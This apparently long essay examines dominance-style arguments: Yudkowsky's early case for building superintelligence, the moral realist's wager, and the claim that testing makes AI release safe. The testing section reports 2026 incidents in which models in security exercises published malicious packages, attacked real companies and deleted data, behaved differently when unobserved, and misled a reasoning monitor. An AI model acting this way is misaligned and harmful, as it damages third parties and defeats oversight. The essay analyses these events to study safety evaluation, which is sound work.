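Yudkowsky warns that he reconstructed this version from memory and doesn't fully trust it, but he used the same reasoning in messages he wrote at the time. In February 1999, he explained to the philosopher Nick Bostrom how an AI that started with no goals could acquire some. It would consider two propositions, that some goal has nonzero value and that every goal has zero value. The second "cancels out", so the AI can act as if the first were true. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, another mailing-list message, shows why people find this kind of reasoning attractive.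 The writer's dedication to the Singularity (the creation of minds greater than ours) hardly changed as the probabilities under discussion varied between 0% and 90%, which made it possible to consider arguments on both sides "calmly and without worry".

### How the second column disappears

In a decision table, the 1997 argument looks like this:

| | Life has a meaning | Life has no meaning |
|---|---|---|
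| Build a superintelligence | It finds the meaning and acts on it | 0 |
| Do not build one | People go on without knowing it | 0 |

Let m be the probability that life has a meaning, and let the results in the first column be worth a and b. The difference in expected value between building and not building is

m(a − b) + (1 − m)(0 − 0) = m(a − b).

The second column doesn't affect the comparison because both its cells contain the same number. Building therefore weakly dominates not building if a is greater than b. It makes no difference whether m is 99% or 1%, as long as it is above zero.

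Yudkowsky later noticed that the argument works equally well if both cells contain 100, since 100 − 100 is also 0. A world in which everything is equally meaningful affects the choice no more than a meaningless one does. He had been thinking of utility as a substance that a meaningless life would lack. In decision theory, utility only represents preferences between outcomes. Adding the same amount to every outcome changes no choice, so a utility of zero no more means an absence of value than 0 °C means an absence of heat. The column can be ignored only if all its outcomes are equally good. That is a much stronger claim than that life has no objective meaning, but the argument treats the two as the same.

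Yudkowsky found another mistake behind the first column. He had thought of "should" as a force that compels any mind that recognizes it, so a superintelligence that discovered what was right would be bound to do it. In January 1999, when someone complained that every definition of objective morality was circular, he suggested "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. If whatever superintelligences choose is right by definition, the top left cell cannot turn out badly.

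He believed he had proved that he could ignore the case where nothing matters, so he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" carefully. He was good at refuting other people's arguments, and he thinks he would have found the gap in his own if he had tried as hard to refute it.

### Things that matter to someone

In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a message of March 1999, Dan Fabulich objected that Yudkowsky was treating "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" as the only possibilities. Yudkowsky's two propositions, that some goal has value and that none does, seem exhaustive, but they leave out, among other cases, a goal that has value for one person and for nobody else. If an AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, the AI might be right to count that as good and Fabulich right to count it as bad. He wrote that this possibility "does NOT drop out of the equation", and that if it is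 the true one, he should not support building such an AI.

Yudkowsky replied within hours that he had already separated his design from objective morality. The AI only had to assume that one option was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This would not protect Fabulich, because the option that is most correct to the AI may be to use his body as raw material. By September 2000, however, Yudkowsky had adopted a "split-case scenario", with one case for objective morality and one for subjective morality. He thought programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if there turned out to be no "meaning of life".

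Bostrom had already proposed something similar in the 1999 exchange. He suggested building in respect for human rights and letting the AI change its values if it discovered an objective morality. With Fabulich's missing state and Bostrom's missing option, the table becomes:

| | There is an objective morality | Things matter only to those who care about them | All outcomes are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
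| Build an AI without giving it values | It finds the morality and follows it | It may destroy what people care about | Tie |
| Build one that respects human rights by default | It finds the morality and follows it | It goes on respecting human rights | Tie |
| Build neither | People go on without knowing it | People keep what they care about | Tie |

If these cells are right, Bostrom's option weakly dominates the first row. Yudkowsky told Bostrom he would be happy with this option as an outcome of the debate, but he worried that an AI might go insane if its built-in goals conflicted with goals it worked out for itself.

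The last column still doesn't affect the decision, so that part of the 1997 argument holds. But the middle column does, even for someone who thinks it very unlikely. Suppose a person gives the first column a probability of 9%, the middle 1% and the last 90%. Suppose also that, compared with building neither, building an AI without values gains 1 in the first column and loses 99 in the middle one. The difference in expected value is then 0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = −0.90, so the person should not build it.

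### A machine that learns what is right and does something else

The other missing branch belongs in the first column, where a superintelligence might discover the moral truth but not be motivated to follow it, just as it might understand people's wishes without caring about them. The cells that read "finds the morality and follows it" are correct only if this doesn't happen.

Some people who believe in objective morality argue that a supremely rational mind would not turn the world into paper clips, and they defend this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagined a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. This seems irrational, and they argue that turning the world into paper clips is irrational too. But Parfit's man has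 no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will hurt just as much and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label, so more information would not change his mind. He is irrational if being rational includes having sensible aims, but it is an open question whether a machine that is brilliant at prediction and planning would be rational in that sense.

A critic can use either missing branch to answer Yudkowsky's old reply about extinction. The critic can oppose extinction because people want to live, whether or not it is objectively wrong. Or the critic can believe that killing everyone would be objectively wrong and that the machine would do it anyway.

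### The realist's wager

Philosophers have made similar arguments about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. Normative realism here means the view that there are facts about what matters and what we ought to do that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Non-naturalist realists add that these facts can't be reduced to facts about the natural world. Nihilism denies that there are any facts about what matters or what we ought to do. The "realist's wager" is that we should act as if realism is true, even if it is probably false, because if it is false, nothing matters.

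In *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, the writer Brian Tomasik sets out the sum. If P is the probability that moral realism is true, the expected value of an action is

P × (its value if realism is true) + (1 − P) × 0.

The second term vanishes for the same reason as Yudkowsky's second column.

Parfit's own wager, near the end of *On What Matters* (2011), is about what to believe. *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?* defends the wager and presents it as a table. An "irreducibly normative" truth is one about what we have reason to do or believe that cannot be fully analysed in terms of desires, conventions or other non-normative facts.

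| | There are irreducibly normative truths | There are none |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that there are | Believe what we ought to believe | Neutral |
| Believe that there are none | Believe what we ought not to believe | Neutral |
| Suspend belief | Fail to believe what we ought to believe | Neutral |

Believing in irreducibly normative truths superdominates the alternatives, because its worst result is as good as their best. The paper adds a principle that we have at least some reason to do whatever superdominates every alternative. Such a reason would be irreducibly normative, so the paper concludes that irreducibly normative truths exist. It concedes that there is something circular about this argument, but replies that the main argument against such truths, which appeals to Ockham's razor (the principle that simpler theories are better), is circular in a similar way.

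The paper also claims that Parfit's wager, unlike Pascal's, avoids the problem of rival gods. A rival would have to be a world where normative truths exist but we ought not to believe in them, and the paper says nothing motivates such a view. But one is easy to invent. Suppose a tyrant who can read minds will torture a thousand people unless you believe that there are no normative truths. If there are such truths, one of them is plausibly that you ought to believe there are none, if you can. The top left cell is then wrong. A defender could reply that only evidence can be a reason for belief, and that a threat is not evidence. But the fact that a belief is the best bet isn't evidence either, so this reply would also undermine the wager.

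The philosopher Guy Kahane has a different version. If nothing matters, it doesn't matter whether we believe that. If something matters, falsely believing that nothing does could stop us from caring about it, which would matter a great deal. His argument depends on the psychological claim that people who came to believe in nihilism would lose their other beliefs about what is good or bad. Parfit's defender doubts this, because people can think that suffering is bad without thinking that it is bad independently of everyone's attitudes. That possibility is also a problem for anyone who uses the wager to decide how to act, because it is the case Fabulich said Yudkowsky had left out.

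### Martha's deal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests the realist's wager by asking which bets its supporters would accept. An angel called Martha, who knows the truth about metaethics, offers you a deal. If non-naturalist realism is true, she will give you $100. If it is false, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Carlsmith works out what an extreme wagerer would make of this:

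| | Non-naturalist realism | Things matter in a purely natural world | Nihilism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Result of the deal | $100 | Everyone burns | Everyone burns |
| Contribution to expected value | $1 | None | None |

The deal is worth $1, so the wagerer should accept it despite a 99% chance that more than a hundred people will burn to death, but Carlsmith would refuse it.

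Carlsmith's immediate objection is that 0% is far too confident. If the burning is as bad as losing $1 billion, for example, the deal is bad if the middle column has a probability above one in a billion, and hardly anyone could be sure enough to rule that out on such a difficult subject. Some philosophers do write as if they were that sure. Carlsmith quotes Parfit's remark that if naturalism were true, he and many others would have wasted much of their lives. But philosophers who say this have seldom considered what odds they would accept on it.

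Carlsmith's next example involves no horrors and gives the middle column some weight. Martha offers two buttons. The red one saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true, and the blue one saves N lives if it is false. Suppose someone assigns 10% to realism, 1% to things mattering in a purely natural world, and 89% to nihilism. If lives saved under nihilism count for nothing, the red button is worth 10% × 1, or a tenth of a life, and the blue button is worth 1% × N. The two are equal when N is 10, so this person should be indifferent between a 10% chance of saving one life and a 90% chance of saving ten. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if it saved only half a life on average.

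A wagerer might say that lives matter more if realism is true, perhaps ten times more, because objective value is special. N then rises to 100. But this invites the many gods objection again. If a theory can gain influence by making everything matter more, realism may lose to other theories. Divine commands might matter more than the abstract facts that secular realists believe in, and the commands of some imaginary god might matter more still. Carlsmith has some sympathy for a modest adjustment, but notes that if the same moral theory holds either way, it is natural to assume that one life matters equally in both cases.

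### Does nihilism leave anyone indifferent?

Carlsmith's second point applies even if nihilism is the only alternative to realism. Martha now offers $100 if nihilism is false, and will burn everyone if it is true. The wagerer would count this as free money. But most people would not want to burn even if nihilism were true, and nihilism gives them no reason to stop minding. Carlsmith contrasts nihilism with "indifference-ism", the view that there are normative facts and that they require us to be indifferent to everything. If nihilism is true, no fact requires us either to care about the children or to be indifferent to them.

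He compares the dispute to a meeting of three tribes who all build the same kind of temple. The first believes that a god called Galumph floats undetectably above its temples, and the second believes that Galumph is the temples. The third has stopped believing in Galumph but loves its temples and will fight for them. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the temples of the first two tribes and burn all the temples of the third. The chairman asks how the deal would affect Galumph. Two tribes say that it would protect him, and the third cannot say that it would harm him, so the chairman concludes that the tribes should accept. The third tribe protests that nobody asked what it wanted.

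The zeros in the wagerer's table are doubtful for another reason. Nihilists think that burning alive has no objective value at all, rather than a value of zero, so the cell should be blank. In 2013 the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that a blank cannot be multiplied or added, so any probability of nihilism above zero leaves the expected value of every act undefined. To get an answer, the wagerer has to leave the blanks out of the sum. Carlsmith would also count what people want in worlds where nihilism is true.

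A wagerer can reply that wanting something does not give it any weight in a decision about what we should do. On this view, accepting the deal would be hard, but it would not be wrong if nihilism is true, so we should accept it. Carlsmith answers that this assumes that only "shoulds" count. A nihilist can still want a deer to escape from barbed wire, see that untangling the deer would free it, and untangle it.

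One reader who had called himself "a sort-of normative realist wagerer" gave Carlsmith a different defence. He said that he could not determine what mattered without realism, rather than that things mattered more with it. This claim is more modest, but it doesn't justify ignoring the column where realism is false. That would require every outcome in the column to be equally good, and being unable to tell which outcomes are better doesn't make them equal. The same reader said that he would refuse Martha's kind of deal even if the condition for winning was that 2 + 2 = 4, so his refusal revealed little about his view of realism. This is a fair complaint about a bet that involves burning children, though it applies less to the choice between the two buttons.

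### Tomasik's objections

Tomasik's first response to the wager was that moral realism is too confused to bet on. He compared betting on it to praying to an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle" in case it exists. He then gave a good answer on the wagerer's behalf, which is that 56.4% of professional philosophers in a survey favoured moral realism and 27.7% favoured anti-realism, so somebody who finds realism incoherent should allow that they may have misunderstood it.

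But he thinks the same modesty counts against the wager. The wager also needs the premise that nothing matters if realism is false, and most people who reject realism deny that. They still care about what happens, much as most atheists still care about behaving well. Anyone who takes philosophers seriously enough to give realism some probability should therefore give some probability to things mattering without it, so the expected stakes if realism is false are no longer zero and could be large.

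Jacy Reese objected that moral realism is, by definition, about what matters and what you should worry about, so it makes no difference whether Tomasik personally cares. Tomasik conceded that this was technically right, but thought the definition had little to do with what people ordinarily mean by morality. He asked what a moral realist would do if objective morality commanded eating live babies. He said that if the moral truth were published in a book, he would read it with interest but not feel obliged to obey it.

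Tomasik allows that the wager may work for someone who cares only about the moral truth, though he thinks caring only about that is itself a subjective choice. Carlsmith makes a similar allowance for people who would otherwise fall into despair. He thinks it is better for them to live for the worlds where realism is true than for none, though he hopes they will come to care about the other worlds too.

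A friend of Carlsmith's wondered whether the wager on moral realism should make him less confident in evolution, because realists have trouble explaining how evolution could have given us true moral beliefs. Carlsmith thinks that would be a mistake, since a person can bet on realism without believing it. But the bet still affects which facts a person plans for. In his view, realists should expect aliens and AIs to agree about morality after enough reflection, as they would about mathematics. Someone who bets on realism would then prepare for superintelligences that converge on the moral truth, and would be unprepared for any that don't. Tomasik similarly warns that if there is no moral truth, it could be dangerous to rely on programming an AI to care about it as a way to make the future go well.

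## The argument that testing makes release safe whatever the tests show

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. Many have published policies on what they will do with the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies. All twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and its developer has to add protections. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the risks "are sufficiently minimized".

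Rules like these suggest a dominance argument. If the tests find that a model is dangerous, the company holds it back, so it can't hurt anyone. If they don't, the model is harmless and the company can release it. A company that tests its models and acts on the results is therefore safe in both cases, even if nobody can agree beforehand how dangerous the next model will be.

I have reconstructed this argument, since no company states it in full and Anthropic comes close to denying it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Support for this may include "evidence that AI models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it,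 because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

The argument's two branches cover every possible test result, if an inconclusive result counts as finding nothing. But they describe the tests, and what matters is the model:

| | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find danger | The company holds back a dangerous model | The company holds back a harmless model |
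| Tests find none | The company releases a dangerous model | The company releases a harmless model |

The argument leaves out the bottom left cell. It also assumes that a model can do no harm while people are testing it or after the company decides not to release it.

### When a lack of evidence is good evidence

Concluding that a model is harmless because tests found no danger is an argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is false because there is no evidence for it. Many logic textbooks call this a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought it was often reasonable to accept the conclusions of such arguments provisionally. For example, if you see and hear no tiger in the room, you can safely conclude that there isn't one.

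The tiger argument works because of a premise that people seldom state. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, sets out the full form: there is no reliable evidence that something is true; if it were true, we could reasonably expect to have such evidence; therefore it is not true. Most disputes are about the second premise. Hinton's example is the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the invasion of 2003. When 1,200 inspectors had found little of interest in 15 months, Tony Blair accepted that there had been no stockpiles ready to use. He had staked his reputation on their existence, so he must have thought a search of that size would have found them.

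Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, says we can rely on an argument of this kind only if the body of evidence contains everything relevant to the question (the closed-world assumption) and somebody has searched it as thoroughly as possible. For example, a traveller who doesn't find Newry in a railway timetable can conclude that the train doesn't stop there only if the timetable is current and complete and she has read all of it.

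Britain's epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, shows what happens when the first condition fails. In the 1980s, the government encouraged people to keep eating beef because there was no evidence that BSE could infect humans. Scientists already knew that diseases of this type take years to produce symptoms, so in the first months of the epidemic there would have been no evidence of human infection whether or not it was happening. BSE did infect people, and some of them died.

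Cummings contrasts this with scrapie, a related disease of sheep. In 1987, a group of researchers reported that there was no evidence that scrapie infects humans. The wording was almost the same as in the assurances about beef, but this conclusion was well supported, because the researchers had studied scrapie and the corresponding human disease in France for 15 years and had reviewed the literature from the rest of the world. Unfortunately, as Cummings (2013) explains in *Public health reasoning*, scientists then used the conclusion extensively when they assessed the risk from BSE, mostly by treating BSE as similar to scrapie. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it relies on an older model's good record to judge a new one.

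Officials can also give an assurance before the search has finished. In December 2011, France recommended that women have one make of breast implant removed. On the same day, Britain's Chief Medical Officer said six times, across a press statement and a letter to doctors, that there was no evidence of various dangers. She had some grounds, including toxicity tests of the filling. But the expert group that looked into the implants did not publish its final report until six months later, when it found that they were two to six times as likely as other implants to rupture or leak.

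Tests of AI models can't fully satisfy the closed-world assumption. Hinton distinguishes between evidence that we know is incomplete, evidence that may be incomplete, and evidence that could never be complete because there is no limit to what might be relevant. He puts drug trials in the last group, since nobody can test a drug on every future patient. Regulators settle for a minimum amount of testing, after which they may call a drug safe enough but never perfectly safe. Nobody can list everything people will ask a model to do either, so a developer can at most hope to show that the model is safe enough. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

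### How much a pass should reassure us

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn proposed in 2004 that arguments from ignorance should be judged by probability, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let d be the probability, before any tests, that a model is dangerous, and let m be the proportion of dangerous models that pass. Assume that there are no false alarms, so every harmless model passes. The probability that a model which has passed is dangerous is then

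P(dangerous, given a pass) = dm / (dm + 1 − d).

Suppose d is 10%, so that out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. If half of the dangerous models pass, 950 models pass in total, and 50 of those, or about 5.3%, are dangerous. If only one dangerous model in twenty passes, 905 models pass, and 5 of those, or about 0.6%, are dangerous.

| Share of dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
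|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 50% |
| Half | 5.3% | 33% |
| One in five | 2.2% | 17% |
| One in twenty | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The dominance argument is correct only in the last row, where the tests miss nothing. In every other row, how reassuring a pass is depends on how likely danger was to begin with, which the argument was supposed to let us ignore. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate of danger and sees a model pass the stricter test ends up almost as worried as someone who starts at 10% and sees it pass the test that misses half.

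Whether to release the model also depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing a harmless model gains 1 and releasing a dangerous one loses L. With a 10% chance of danger and no tests, release is worthwhile only if L is below 9. A pass on the weaker test raises that limit to 18, because 900 harmless models pass for every 50 dangerous ones. A pass on the stricter test raises it to 180. A pass on either test is useful evidence, but neither justifies release if L is 1,000.

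Running more tests helps less if the tests share a weakness. If two tests each miss half of the dangerous models, and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of those models will pass both, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2.7%. But if the same dangerous models pass both tests for the same reason, the chance stays at 5.3%, as it was after the first test.

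### How a dangerous model can pass

A test measures what a model does with the tools, time and instructions that the testers give it. They may miss an ability that a more persistent user later draws out. The assessment of OpenAI's model Astra shows how results depend on these conditions. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. By September, after more evaluations, the company was convinced that it had. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems if it has the right tools and access. Testers who gave it less of either might have reached a different conclusion.

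Testers may also have failed to try the situation in which the model behaves badly. Anthropic learned this from the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, in which its models attacked real computers during exercises. In September it admitted in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never tested a model on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

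The hardest case is a model that can tell when people are testing it. If it behaves better when it believes it is being watched, the tests will make it look safer than it is, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Anthropic saw a small sign of this when it questioned Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst of the incidents, about what it had done. The model was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

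Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped if the target had been real, but Mythos 5 had also said repeatedly that it was in a simulation when it was on the open internet.

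Anthropic therefore tried to find out whether that belief had led Mythos 5 to act. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more often that it could do real harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown pieces of the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

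This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a test by reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what they said. A monitoring system that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's account led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

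### Harm before the result is known

Even tests that never produced a wrong result could do harm while running. The incidents that Anthropic investigated all happened in exercises built by one outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. As is normal in such tests, it was also running without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the released products.

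Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers ran it again from points in the same episode. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, came to light only in August.

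Other organisations had similar trouble. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation would not fully solve the problem unless testers also stopped running tests that allow it.

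The harm so far has been limited. Anthropic found that its models stuck to their assigned task, did not work together and never tried to hide their actions. It also believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. But the same mistake with a more capable model could be much worse, and testers would correctly judge the model dangerous only after the damage was done.

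OpenAI's framework deals with part of this problem by requiring safeguards during development, not only before release, for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. But the company learns that a model has reached the threshold by testing it, so it has to contain the model before it knows whether containment is necessary. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for less capable models too. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The argument is therefore wrong to treat testing as free and harmless.

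Anthropic's search for further incidents is itself an argument from ignorance. Its first scan of about 141,000 test records found three incidents, but it overlooked a group of records in which the models also had internet access, including the record of a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

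That is much better evidence than the first scan provided, partly because the search had four known cases to find and found them all. A search that missed half of such cases at random would have only a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. But four cases are too few to prove that the search misses hardly anything, since it would still find them all about 41% of the time if it missed one case in five. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

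### What happens to a model that fails

In the argument's other branch, the tests find danger and the company holds the model back. But companies don't always hold back a model they find dangerous. When OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it prepared stronger safeguards for the model's release. Its framework allows release once the company has reduced the risk enough. The company uses more tests to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and those tests can also miss problems.

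Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause development and deployment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing both if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It worries that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

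A company that holds back a model may still use it internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

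These sources are anonymous, and what they describe is mostly opinion. But Anthropic wrote in its reply to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model inside an AI company may have access to valuable computers and software, and somebody may steal the model. In its policy, Anthropic also expects that the risk of sabotage will, in the near term, come mostly from systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because such systems could influence the training of their successors and tamper with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

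The two branches are connected, because using a dangerous in-house model to help test the next one makes the next model's pass weaker evidence of safety. In the formula above, holding back the first model would then raise m for the second. Anthropic accepts that if AI systems do much of the work of assessing risk, people will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

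Companies have begun to treat internal use as a risk that needs its own checks. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly. These commitments improve on rules that apply only at release, though the model may already be in use internally during those 30 days.

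### Unproven safety is not proof of danger

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is dangerous because nobody has proved it safe. This is also an argument from ignorance, and it needs a second premise, that we could reasonably expect to have proof if the model were safe. That premise is usually false for a new AI model. Nobody can prove that a model will behave well in every situation, so we would expect to lack a proof whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

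The mistake is easy to make because it resembles good advice. Walton thought that if you don't know whether a gun is loaded, it is prudent to assume that it is. Hinton agrees with the advice but doesn't think it should be called an inference that the gun is loaded. We can infer only that it might be, which is reason enough not to point it at anyone. Similarly, it is sensible not to bet your entire fortune on black at roulette, but that is no reason to believe black will lose.

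The same distinction applies to an inconclusive test. If dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to produce an inconclusive result, a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous still has a 10% chance afterwards. If 60% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones produce it, the chance rises to about 18%. The company may be right to hold the model back at 18%, or even at 10%, if a dangerous release would be bad enough, but that decision is based on the stakes. People who instead say that the model is dangerous are claiming more than the test has shown, and they make it harder to see when better evidence should change the decision.

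### Does imperfect testing still help?

A defender of testing can accept all of this and reply that imperfect tests are better than none. Suppose a company would release 100 models without testing, 10 of them dangerous. A test that misses half of the dangerous models prevents five dangerous releases, and a test that misses one in twenty prevents nine or ten.

This reply is largely right, and it supports a weaker dominance argument. Testing each model and acting on the result weakly dominates releasing every model untested, as long as the tests are free, do no harm and raise no false alarms. If a model is dangerous and the tests detect it, testing is better. If the tests miss the danger, or if the model is harmless, the result is the same. But testing doesn't dominate keeping the models back, because not releasing a model is better when it is dangerous and the tests have missed it.

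The weaker argument also requires people to be as careful with a model that has passed as they would have been with an untested one, and they may not be. Suppose a company responds to a pass on the weaker test by giving the model access to twice as many important systems, which doubles the expected harm from a dangerous model. Five dangerous models then do as much harm as ten would have done, and testing has no benefit. With the stricter test, complacency would have to make each dangerous model twenty times as harmful to cancel the benefit.

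The companies' best protection against complacency is to keep other safeguards in place after a model passes. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, it found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. The cyberattack filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth. The company already knew about these cases, so the results may not predict how well the safeguards would handle something new. If a danger appears that the tests missed, a company can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back copies of a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work.

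Companies can also try to reduce the number of dangerous models that pass their tests. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its tests, and plans to have people deliberately try to defeat its auditing methods, which should give it a better idea of how much those methods miss. Outsiders may look for problems where a company's own staff would not. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently, with access to its records and employees. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI bringing in METR and three other organisations to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also says it wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses trial and error, so that they would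 start making the case for safety before a model was ready for release.

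## The argument that precaution costs nothing if the danger is unreal

In 2007 Greg Craven, who taught science at a high school in Oregon, posted a lecture about global warming called "The Most Terrifying Video You'll Ever See". The Christian Science Monitor gave its length as nine minutes and 33 seconds, and it attracted millions of views. On a whiteboard, Craven drew a grid much like this one:

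| | Global warming is a real danger | The danger is unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | We pay, and avoid a catastrophe | We pay for nothing |
| Take none | Catastrophe | All is well |

He argued that people could stop debating which column was right, because "the risk of not acting far outweighs the risk of acting" (quoted in IEMA, 2008).

Craven compared the worst cell in each row, so his is not a dominance argument. In the right-hand column, people who took precautions are worse off than those who didn't. Precaution would dominate only if it were free or worth having for other reasons, and people often argue as if it were. In a 2009 newspaper cartoon by Joel Pett, a man at a climate summit asks, "What if it's a big hoax and we create a better world for nothing?"

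The problem with the grid is that any threat can go at the top of it. Suppose somebody warns that aliens will invade unless every country spends half its income on a shield in orbit. If the aliens are real, the shield saves everyone, and if they aren't, it leaves us poor. Since being poor is better than being dead, we should build the shield by the grid's reasoning. The same reasoning would justify precautions against every other disaster that anyone could imagine.

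The grid lists every possible state, because the aliens are either coming or not. But it either leaves out the cost of the precaution or sets it against the catastrophe as if the two were equally likely. dana1981 (2014), in *Time is running out on climate denial*, defends Craven's grid as a look at the extreme possible outcomes. That is a good way to see what is at stake, but the grid gives a remote danger as much space as a likely one. Stoat's *Greg Craven's viral climate 'decision grid' video* (2015), which calls the video "terrible", also complains that the cell for acting against a real danger doesn't deserve a happy face. Precautions still cost money when the danger is real.

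### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose that a precaution costs C in every case and saves B if the danger is real, and let p be the probability that it is real. Then

EV(precaution) − EV(none) = p(B − C) − (1 − p)C = pB − C,

which is positive only if p is greater than C/B. If a flood barrier costs 1 and would prevent damage of 50, a town should build it if the chance of a flood is above 1/50, or 2%. At 10%, the barrier is worth 4 more than it costs. At 1%, it loses the town half a unit. This is the break-even probability again, with a gain of 1 for a town that skips the barrier and stays dry, and a loss of 49 if it floods.

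When C is zero, the threshold is also zero, so any possible danger justifies the precaution. This is the dominance argument, and it is valid for precautions that are free. When C is above zero, somebody has to estimate p and compare it with the threshold. The evidence for global warming is so strong that Craven's conclusion can easily pass this test, although his grid doesn't show that it does. If the chance of an alien invasion is one in a billion, the shield would have to save more than a billion times its cost to be justified.

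A defender of the shield could say that extinction is infinitely bad, which brings C/B back down to zero. That would also make every precaution against every conceivable route to extinction compulsory, even though some interfere with each other and nobody could take them all. Pascal's wager has the same problem when rival gods demand incompatible forms of worship.

Most precautions only make a disaster less likely. If one reduces the probability from p to q, it saves (p − q)B on average, and it is worthwhile only if p − q is greater than C/B. A barrier that holds back half of all floods therefore needs a 4% chance of a flood. People who argue for a precaution usually quote p. They less often say how far the precaution would reduce it, which matters just as much. (The economist John Quiggin has a separate case for caution, based on bad surprises that nobody has listed.)

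### Is a pause in AI cheap insurance?

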